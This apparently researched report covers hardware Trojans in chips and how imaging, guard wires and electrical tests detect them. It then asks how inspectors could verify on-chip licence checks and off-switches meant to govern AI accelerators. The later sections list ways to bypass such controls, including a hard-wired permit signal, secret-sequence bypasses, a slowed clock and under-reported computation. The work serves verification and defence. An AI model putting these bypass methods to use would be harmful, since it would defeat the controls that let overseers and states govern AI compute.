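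In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues group visual inspection with side-channel measurements as methods that catch large attacks. Side-channel measurements compare a chip's power consumption, timing or radiation with those of a chip known to be sound, and can reveal an alteration only if the difference exceeds the normal variation between chips. Becker and colleagues, citing work from 2007, say that such methods typically miss anything more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design. A Trojan of fewer than 100,000 cells could therefore go unnoticed on a die with a billion cells.

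An image that can identify single cells will show two extra cells, provided it covers the right place and someone notices them among the hundreds of thousands of false flags estimated earlier for a whole die. Software that only checks whether a gap is full could miss the capacitor, because designers commonly fill gaps with capacitor cells. The software has to check that each gap contains the filler cell that the layout specifies.

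Imaging only the block that holds the secrets is riskier, because the two cells can be anywhere on the die. However, Trippel and colleagues observe that every documented Trojan that an attacker can control needs a wire that touches, or runs directly beside, a security-critical wire. An inspector who photographs every metal layer of the block should therefore see one end of the Trojan's wiring, even if its cells are far away.

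Functional tests are a poor substitute here because they are unlikely to trigger A2. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes detecting analogue Trojans from within the processor. But the foundry also makes the detector and could alter it, as it could a self-test.

### Guard wires

Designers can also make an attack on a particular wire easier to detect. In *T-TER*, the designer marks the wires that matter for security, and software surrounds them on every side, including above and below, with guard wires that have no other function. Filling the gaps between cells does not keep A2 out, because earlier researchers found it feasible to fill at most 95% of the places, and A2 needs only 20 places.

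An attacker has to remove, move or bend a guard wire to reach the wire it protects. Removing the guard wire breaks a connection, which a continuity test reveals. Moving it can be detected by checking for the faint signal that leaks between neighbouring wires, which the guard wire no longer picks up. A bent guard wire passes both tests, but it is longer and has more corners than it should. A tester can detect this with time-domain reflectometry, sending a steep voltage pulse down the wire and measuring the reflections from each bend.

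The pulse has to be extremely steep. By the rule that Trippel and colleagues use, a wire produces distinct reflections only if

T_rise < 2 T_pd

where T_rise is the time the pulse takes to rise and T_pd is the time it takes to travel along the wire. At half the speed of light, a pulse crosses 100 µm in 0.67 picoseconds, so it would have to rise in less than 1.3 picoseconds. Trippel and colleagues cite instruments that work at terahertz frequencies and locate faults in chip wiring to within nanometres.

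They tried the method on a design with a processor, cryptographic circuits and other blocks. They used it to guard the bit that grants a program full privileges, a signal that reports a finished calculation, and the 128 bits of an encryption key. The overhead was about 1%. The design ran at 100 MHz, and an accelerator with faster, denser wiring may have less room to spare. Thinner wires also have higher resistance, which weakens and spreads out the pulse, so reflectometry could become harder at 5 nm and below.

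Guard wires also help an inspector who uses images. They are part of the layout, so an image can reveal a missing or bent guard wire, and their locations show where sharp images matter most. But they protect only the wires the designer thought to mark. They don't prevent someone from changing the doping or swapping a cell for a look-alike, since neither change needs a new wire.

### When the reference is wrong

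Imaging cannot catch a backdoor that the layout already contains, and the designer may not notice it either. Dubrova and colleagues point out that a few extra lines among the millions in a design tool could insert one. Becker and colleagues cite an early example in which a change to a processor's logic description gave an attacker complete control of the machine after it received a particular network packet.

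Most electrical checks fail too, because their reference also contains the backdoor. If the designer calculates the self-test's expected checksum from the altered design, the chip will produce that checksum. Comparing the power consumption of different chips doesn't help either, because they all contain the backdoor. The best time to look is before manufacture. Becker and colleagues point out that test-generation software can take a Trojan's gates into account when they are in the netlist, whereas someone testing a finished chip against a clean netlist doesn't know the gates exist. Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every possible input, but only if someone has thought of the property, such as "no packet can change the privilege level".

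Data written after fabrication is also missing from the layout. Firmware, the software that controls the chip's basic functions, is often stored in a separate memory chip. Settings and keys may be stored in fuses, tiny elements that can each be changed once to store a bit. Dubrova and colleagues say that almost all modern chips of any complexity have a set of fuses, for repairing memory or storing keys. A wrong setting might leave a debugging port open. The layout shows every fuse but not its value, and values can legitimately differ from one chip to the next.

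An image may not show the stored value either. The security company IOActive (2025) examined a type of fuse in which a high voltage ruptures a thin layer of insulator, and reports that all bits look the same under an SEM. It suggests using voltage contrast, which also reveals doping. This can help a forensic laboratory, but it destroys the chip and doesn't reveal the settings of other chips. For chips in use, the owner has to read the settings electrically and check the firmware against a version signed by its author. Keys are harder to check because a secure chip never reveals them. A test can confirm that the chip holds the right key, but it can't rule out that someone else has a copy.

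An attacker could also alter the layout file after it leaves the designer. Comparing the chip with the designer's original file will reveal the change. But if the inspector gets the file from the foundry, or if the attacker has also replaced the designer's copy, the chip will match the altered file.

Unlike the other problems, this one is easy to address. When the design is complete, the designer can calculate a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does, and give it to someone outside the company. The inspector then checks the hash before using the file. The designer should also confirm that the layout still corresponds to the netlist, and the netlist to the RTL, because a hash only shows that the file has not changed since the designer calculated it. The hash cannot cover the internal geometry of the standard cells if the foundry supplies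 it and merges it into the file later. Factory tests based on the original netlist would also detect many changes in connections, but not a circuit that activates only on a rare trigger.

### Alterations and the methods that can find them

Side-channel methods need a reference chip known to be sound, but verifying one by delayering destroys it. A laboratory can therefore record the chip's power consumption and timing before taking it apart. If the images show no alteration, the recordings can serve as a reference for the remaining chips. Becker and colleagues doubted that anyone could verify that such a chip was free of dopant Trojans, but voltage contrast makes this check more feasible, at least for small blocks.

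Some changes only make a chip fail early. Becker and colleagues cite a Trojan that speeds up ageing by changing the concentration of dopants, and Dubrova and colleagues list thinner wires, weaker transistors and exposure to radiation as other ways to do this. According to Dubrova and colleagues, such chips fail when the affected part is under heavy load, so a high-load stress test may expose them.

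In the table, "images" means ordinary SEM or X-ray pictures that cover the altered area, resolve its smallest features and are compared with the layout.

| Alteration | Images | Voltage contrast | Functional tests and self-tests | Side-channel measurements | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added digital circuit | Yes | Not needed | Only if a test triggers it | If it is large | Guard wires |
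| A2 or similar analogue circuit | Yes, but easy to overlook | Not needed | Unlikely | Unlikely | Guard wires |
| Rerouted wire | Yes, with every metal layer | Not needed | Often, if it changes the logic | Unlikely | Guard wires, for marked wires |
| Exchanged look-alike cell | Often no | Possibly | Often, if a test uses the cell | Unlikely | Leaving such cells out of the design |
| Doping that fixes a gate's output | No | Yes, shown at 180 nm | Usually with scan chains; a fixed self-test can miss it | Unlikely | Self-test with a key |
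| Doping that leaks a key through power consumption | No | Possibly | No | Only if the tester knows the pattern | None shown |
| Early ageing | Only if shapes change beyond the tolerance | Unlikely | Stress tests may | Possibly | Lifetime tests on samples |
| Backdoor in the original design | No | No | Only if a test triggers it | No | Checks of the RTL and netlist |
| Firmware, keys and fuse settings | No | Some stored bits | Partly, by reading them back | Unlikely | Signed firmware |
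| Layout altered before it became the reference | No | No | Often, with tests from the original netlist | No | Hash held by an outsider |

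## What could an inspector of AI chips conclude from an image?

Imaging an accelerator matters most if some of its circuits are meant to enforce a rule. Several proposals for governing AI would have chips report their location, limit what their owners can do with them, or provide evidence of the work they have done. Anyone who relied on such a chip would also be relying on its designer and its foundry, and might not trust either of them.

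### Proposals that depend on trusted silicon

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date. Where the rules required it, the chip would also need a current operating licence, a code that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The chip could also attest to its work by signing a statement about it with a secret key, so that others can tell the statement is genuine. A developer could then prove how much computation a training run used without handing over the data. CNAS considers export controls an especially promising early use, because a smuggled chip could be denied a licence.

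*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, encrypt what leaves the enclosure and check the accelerator's work against a set of rules. It could confirm the chip's rough location by timing messages to a known landmark, or stop a training run that exceeded an agreed amount of computation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how states could use such processors to make verifiable claims about what their chips have done and will do.

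A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists on-chip mechanisms and remote deactivation among the ways to check that nobody is using AI chips for prohibited training. If the available checks are not good enough, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off.

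The earlier sections dealt with a company that doubted its foundry. Under an agreement between states, the chips' owner has to prove something to others, who may suspect that the owner, the designer and the foundry are working together. An inspection arranged by the owner would not convince them. The workshop notes *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* make the same point about buyers who test a few spare chips themselves.

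The chip's owner may also be suspicious, because a circuit that can block a chip could be used for sabotage. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a state could plant a backdoor that disables accelerators on a signal or a timer, or that introduces subtle errors to slow a rival's work. An inspection therefore has to show the owner that the circuit only enforces the agreed rule, as well as showing the other side that the rule cannot be evaded.

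### What the proposals say about checking the silicon

CNAS calls for inspections where necessary to ensure nobody tampers with the chips. Petrie and Aarne also want outsiders to be able to check the guarantee processor itself. They suggest publishing its design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. When discussing the processor, they don't specify which imaging method to use or how many alterations it would have to find.

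Petrie and colleagues describe how such checks might begin once major governments decided to cooperate. The manufacturer would share its design documents and source code, experts from the other side would review each decision, and a laboratory would take some components apart to see whether they matched the documents. They acknowledge that the first chips would not be entirely trustworthy, because no international body had watched their production.

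*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes monitoring chip production by placing inspectors and cameras in factories, interviewing employees and documenting every transfer of components. This could reveal unreported wafers or an undeclared production line. But an inspector on the factory floor cannot see whether a mask contains an extra gate, so someone still has to examine the circuit.

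An inspector could also check chips during manufacture, while each layer is still exposed. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, a patent by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021), describes comparing three-dimensional images built from the layout with images built from production-line measurements. A foundry makes many such measurements anyway to control its process, and they don't require taking apart a finished chip. However, the instruments and the data belong to the party under inspection.

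An inspector need not rely on any one of these checks alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique gives sufficient protection and recommend the strongest checks for the most critical chips. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* sets a much higher research goal of automatic, non-destructive and error-free reverse engineering. The wire-tracing software described earlier, with errors in 0.6% of metal lines, is far from meeting that goal.

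### From one image to a claim about every chip

Suppose a laboratory images a chip and finds no unexplained difference from the layout. To conclude that the chips in a data centre do only what the parties agreed, an inspector needs four premises:

- The layout describes a circuit that does what the parties agreed and nothing else.
- The image shows what is really in the silicon.
- The comparison finds every kind of change that matters.
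- The chips in use are like the chip in the image.

If the layout contains a deliberate flaw, a perfect match only proves that the foundry built the flaw accurately. Petrie and Aarne consider this a serious risk because the states under inspection may help to design the hardware. A state could, for example, make an enclosure vulnerable to a particular laser attack, or add wiring in which one signal disturbs another under rare conditions. Publishing the source code helps, but reviewers also have to confirm that the layout came from that code. They can do this by running the placement-and-routing software again on the published netlist and checking that it produces the same layout file.

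A false image can make a sound chip look altered or an altered chip look sound. Between rival states, the laboratory might also lie. Delayering destroys the chip, so the other side is left with only the pictures. The workshop notes suggest doing the analysis in public, as some vote recounts are. Delegates from both sides could watch the delayering and take away copies of the raw images before any software processes them. After an X-ray scan, a second laboratory can scan the same sample again.

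If the comparison misses some kinds of change, a clean result is weak evidence that an attacker who knows which kinds hasn't altered the chip. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the chip has been altered and uses a method that finds 90% of alterations. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. But if the attacker chose an alteration that the method finds only 10% of the time, the same result lowers it only to about 9%.

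The parties can test the comparison by mixing deliberately altered chips into the samples and keeping a sealed list of them. The workshop notes propose this mainly to catch inspectors who do not bother to look. But the manufacturer would have to make the altered chips, which could create new opportunities for an attack. It would also be unclear how to settle a dispute over a flagged chip that is not on the list, because either the manufacturer has altered it or the inspector is wrong or lying. Editing a copy of the layout, as Moos did for the 2023 blind test, avoids making altered chips. A neutral person could secretly edit the file before the inspector receives it.

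Inspectors can't draw conclusions about the chips in use from an imaged chip that differs from them, even if the inspection is complete and correct. An alteration made through the masks may still be on only some of the chips, because a foundry could keep a second set of masks for some of its wafers. A destroyed chip is useful only as evidence about other chips, so it matters how the inspectors select their samples. They also have to know which chip they are destroying. A chip normally identifies itself by signing a message with its secret key, which it cannot do after delayering. It could sign a fresh message in front of both sides just before the laboratory opens it, although this proves only that the chip holds the right key.

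An image that shows an alteration can be strong evidence of cheating even when one that showed none would be only weak evidence against it, because showing an alteration requires fewer assumptions than ruling one out. If both sides accept the layout and watched the imaging, one extra circuit that the foundry cannot explain is enough to show that this chip departs from its design. The inspector doesn't need a comparison that finds every alteration or a sample that represents every other chip.

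### Who may see the layout

All of this assumes that the inspector has a layout to compare with the image. *ZTEE*, an analysis of hardware supply chains by the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, explains why a layout is hard to obtain. The designer usually owns most of the logic description but licenses some parts, such as memory controllers, from companies that forbid publication. To produce the layout, the designer also needs the foundry's process design kit, which contains the standard cells and the rules for using them. The kit can reveal how the foundry's process works, so the foundry's confidentiality agreements cover any layout made with it.

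Companies also keep designs secret for security, because hiding a design slows attackers down. Flashbots notes that Common Criteria, the standard used to evaluate almost all secure hardware, explicitly rewards designers for keeping designs confidential. The layout of a leading accelerator would also be very valuable to a competitor. Two rival states may therefore be the most reluctant to share the layout file, even though they may have the greatest need for an inspection.

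A competitor who buys a chip can extract much of the netlist from images, though at far greater cost than from the layout file, so withholding the file protects less than it seems to. The designer and foundry therefore have to worry about who gets the images as well as who gets the file.

The foundry could show the layout to a few people it trusts instead of publishing it. Flashbots proposes that this committee state publicly that the layout follows from the published netlist and that an image matches the layout according to a public comparison program. If every member has to agree, one honest member can prevent a false statement. Flashbots admits that trust in the committee would be limited if the foundry chose its members. Ilhan and colleagues favour neutral verification authorities for a similar reason.

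A cryptographic proof could replace the committee and convince outsiders that the image matched the layout without itself revealing the layout, but producing it would take a lot of computation. Neither a proof nor a committee would show that the image came from a real chip. The foundry could also refuse to take part, because an image proven to match a secret layout reveals much of that layout. Flashbots fears that foundries might deny their best processes to designers who attempt such proofs.

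An inspector can compare one chip with another without a layout. This also avoids many false positives, because both chips have the same rounded corners and filler metal. It could reveal an alteration present on only some chips, perhaps because the foundry used two sets of masks. But if every chip contains the same Trojan, they will all match. Chip-to-chip comparison is therefore most useful after someone has checked one chip against an honest layout and can use its images as the reference for the rest.

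An inspector can also compare parts of the same chip. Rubin's multiprocessors should all be identical, so comparing them would reveal an extra circuit in one of them. This method would miss a circuit present in all of them, and it may not work for the security module, since the chip may have only one.

Revealing only one block may also be enough. Petrie and Aarne recommend dedicated areas for the guarantee processor so that its designer can publish them without exposing the rest of the accelerator. At 3 nm the foundry would still have to agree, because the block uses its standard cells. It might accept a more limited disclosure, such as the positions of the vias in those cells. Dorschel and colleagues' software needs only these positions to compare cells, although an inspector would have to trust the foundry's drawings of the cells.

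### A security block imaged alone

Suppose an accelerator made at 3 nm contains a security block of 0.1 by 0.1 mm, 1/80,000 of the area of its 800 mm² die. The block receives an operating licence, checks its signature and expiry date, and sends a "permit" signal that allows the accelerator to run. The designer has published only this block. Preparation would take weeks, but photographing the block in every layer would take an electron microscope only minutes.

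If the images match, the inspector has good evidence that the block on this chip contains the published circuit and no added circuitry. The inspector still needs the separate precautions described earlier for look-alike cells, doping and stored data, which are practical for a block this small. The inspector can also test the block electrically with an expired licence, a forged one and a valid one. Together, these checks could provide strong evidence that the block works as published.

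An image can also help an inspector check how the chip's secret key is protected. If the manufacturer writes the key into the chip, it can keep a copy, and no image would show this. Flashbots prefers that a random number generator on the chip create the key after manufacture, in storage that only the generator can write to. An inspector who traces the wires can check that nothing else can write to this storage and that the wires carrying the key lead only to the circuits that use it.

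Wires from other parts of the accelerator could complicate the inspection, because the units share the upper metal layers and a wire between two distant units may cross above the block. If the published file contains only the block's own wires, the inspector cannot tell a legitimate crossing from an added connection. The designer has to publish all the layers above the block or keep other units' wires out of that area.

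The most serious weakness lies outside the picture. The permit signal has no effect unless the rest of the accelerator obeys it, and an attacker can leave the block untouched and change what surrounds it:

- A wire outside the block could be cut and its far end connected to the power supply, so that the accelerator always receives permission.
- A few added gates could ignore the block after a secret sequence of instructions.
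- A slower clock could make the block measure time wrongly, so that a licence lasts for years.
- A circuit that counts calculations could report too few, and the block would sign the false number.
- Another processor on the chip could change the data after the block has checked it. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that NVIDIA's GPUs contain 10 to 40 small control cores, and some of these form a system processor with access to everything in the GPU.

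Electrical tests would catch the first of these changes, because an accelerator with a permanent permit signal would keep running without a licence. A chip with a bypass triggered by a secret sequence would pass the same tests. To rule out such a bypass, the inspector has to follow the permit signal to every place where it takes effect. If the signal's wire runs 20 mm across the die, images of a strip 5 µm wide along it would cover 0.1 mm², which is ten times the area of the block but still easily manageable. The inspector also has to check the circuits at the far end, which are spread over the whole die if each multiprocessor responds to the signal separately.

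The chip's architecture therefore determines how much an inspector can conclude from an image of the block. If the permit signal controls a single gate that supplies the clock to the entire accelerator, the inspector can image that gate, the wires leading to it and any alternative clock source. If software on another processor reads the signal and decides what to do, the inspector also has to trust that processor, and can conclude very little from an image of the block about whether the chip needs a licence.

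*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes avoiding a single point of failure by spreading thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each would check for authorisation and could block essential operations. An inspector could image a random sample of them. If an attacker had to disable half the blocks to make the chip useful, ten picked at random would all be intact only about once in a thousand inspections. The images would also have to include the nearby circuits that each block controls, since an attacker could alter those instead. The design would also have to avoid any shared signal, such as a clock, that an attacker could change for all the blocks at once.

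Petrie and Aarne try to avoid trusting the accelerator at all. In their "interlock" design, data entering and leaving the accelerator has to pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer that processor can read, for example in the network controller that connects the accelerator to others. A hidden circuit in the accelerator could still misbehave, but it could not secretly use that route to exchange data with the many other chips needed for a large training run. To check that there is no other route, the inspector would have to examine the package and the circuit board, whose wiring is much coarser than the chip's.

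The interlock makes the guarantee processor larger, however. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to repeat some of the accelerator's calculations at about the speed of one multiprocessor, although they think a lower speed could work. A multiprocessor on Rubin occupies up to 7 mm², which is 700 times the area of the block in this example. A processor of that size would still be much quicker to inspect than the accelerator, but publishing its design would reveal more of the foundry's cells, and inspecting it would produce many more false positives.

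### Designing a chip to be inspected

These problems are easier to solve before manufacture than after. A designer who expects an inspection can put the security functions in one published area, keep wires from other circuits away from it, avoid cells that look alike and send the permit signal to only a few places. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open guarantee processor that other companies could build into their chips would take 10 to 40 person-years of work.

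The designer could go further and make this processor a separate chip on an older node. At 28 nm, for example, an inspector would need less resolution, and most published detection tests cover that node or older ones. Access to the layout is also easier to arrange. Flashbots lists no open design kit for a process more advanced than 130 nm, but it expects that foundries could open some processes at around 28 nm, since they have less to lose from disclosing them. A laboratory could also sacrifice many small security chips without destroying any accelerators.

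A circuit for a simple licence check would stay small even on an older manufacturing process. Scaled by gate pitch and metal pitch, the 300,000 NAND gates that fit into 0.01 mm² at 5 nm would need about 0.07 mm² at 28 nm. Flashbots mentions a 20-fold difference in manufacturing cost between 28 and 130 nm. If the area grows by the same factor, the circuit would still need only about 1.4 mm² at 130 nm. A processor that repeats the work of a multiprocessor would be harder to move to an older process, because its 7 mm² at 3 nm would become more than 60 mm² at 28 nm and it would run more slowly. Encrypting traffic for a modern network controller, which can handle 800 gigabits a second, would be similarly demanding.

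Using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is another way to make alterations harder. An FPGA is a chip with a regular grid of simple logic elements, whose function the owner sets after manufacture by loading a configuration. Petrie and Aarne expect its uniform structure to be easier to check. The owner can also choose among many equivalent configurations, so the foundry cannot know in advance which elements will perform the licence check. An image of the chip does not show whether the configuration can be trusted, but auditors can review that separately.

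Alternatively, the designer could order guarantee processors from three manufacturers and have the processors vote on whether to grant permission, so that one altered processor could not grant it alone. This protects against a dishonest foundry but not against a flaw in a design that all three processors share.

A chip could also be designed for a quicker form of imaging. Flashbots describes a method in which infrared light, shone through the silicon from the back, shows where the lowest metal layer has been left empty. The chip survives, but the light cannot reveal the wires higher up, so the designer has to ensure that any useful Trojan would be large. A trigger that waits for one particular 64-bit number needs more than 100 gates. Packed together, 100 NAND gates form a square nearly 5 µm wide at 28 nm but only about 1.8 µm wide at 5 nm, which is less than twice the wavelength of the light.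 Flashbots considers it an open question how well the method works at smaller nodes.

There are strong objections to putting the security functions on a separate, older chip. The features that make such a chip easier to inspect also make it easier to attack, since, as Flashbots notes, circuits are much harder to probe on denser chips. A separate chip is also easier to disconnect or replace. Petrie and Aarne point out that signals inside the main chip are much harder to modify, and that if the accelerator and the guarantee processor come from the same mask, nobody can divert accelerators before the processor is added. With a separate chip, the owner can bypass the security functions in the package instead of on the die. Such a bypass is easier for an inspector to see, but also easier to build.

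Protection against tampering can also interfere with inspection. An enclosure that wipes the chip's keys when opened will also wipe them when an inspector opens it. The infrared method needs the back of the chip exposed, which rules out some protective meshes and coatings. Flashbots' *Physically Secure Hardware* favors protection based on each chip's own electrical characteristics, which would not interfere with imaging, but describes relying on this alone as probably impractical. If a laboratory images the chip before applying the enclosure, later inspectors can check only the enclosure and have to trust that the laboratory sealed in the chip it examined.

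Designing chips for inspection also doesn't help with accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor built into the main chips would displace older hardware in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Replacing a network controller or adding a plug-in device would be faster. The parties could inspect the new component thoroughly, but they would have to connect it to accelerators not designed for inspection.
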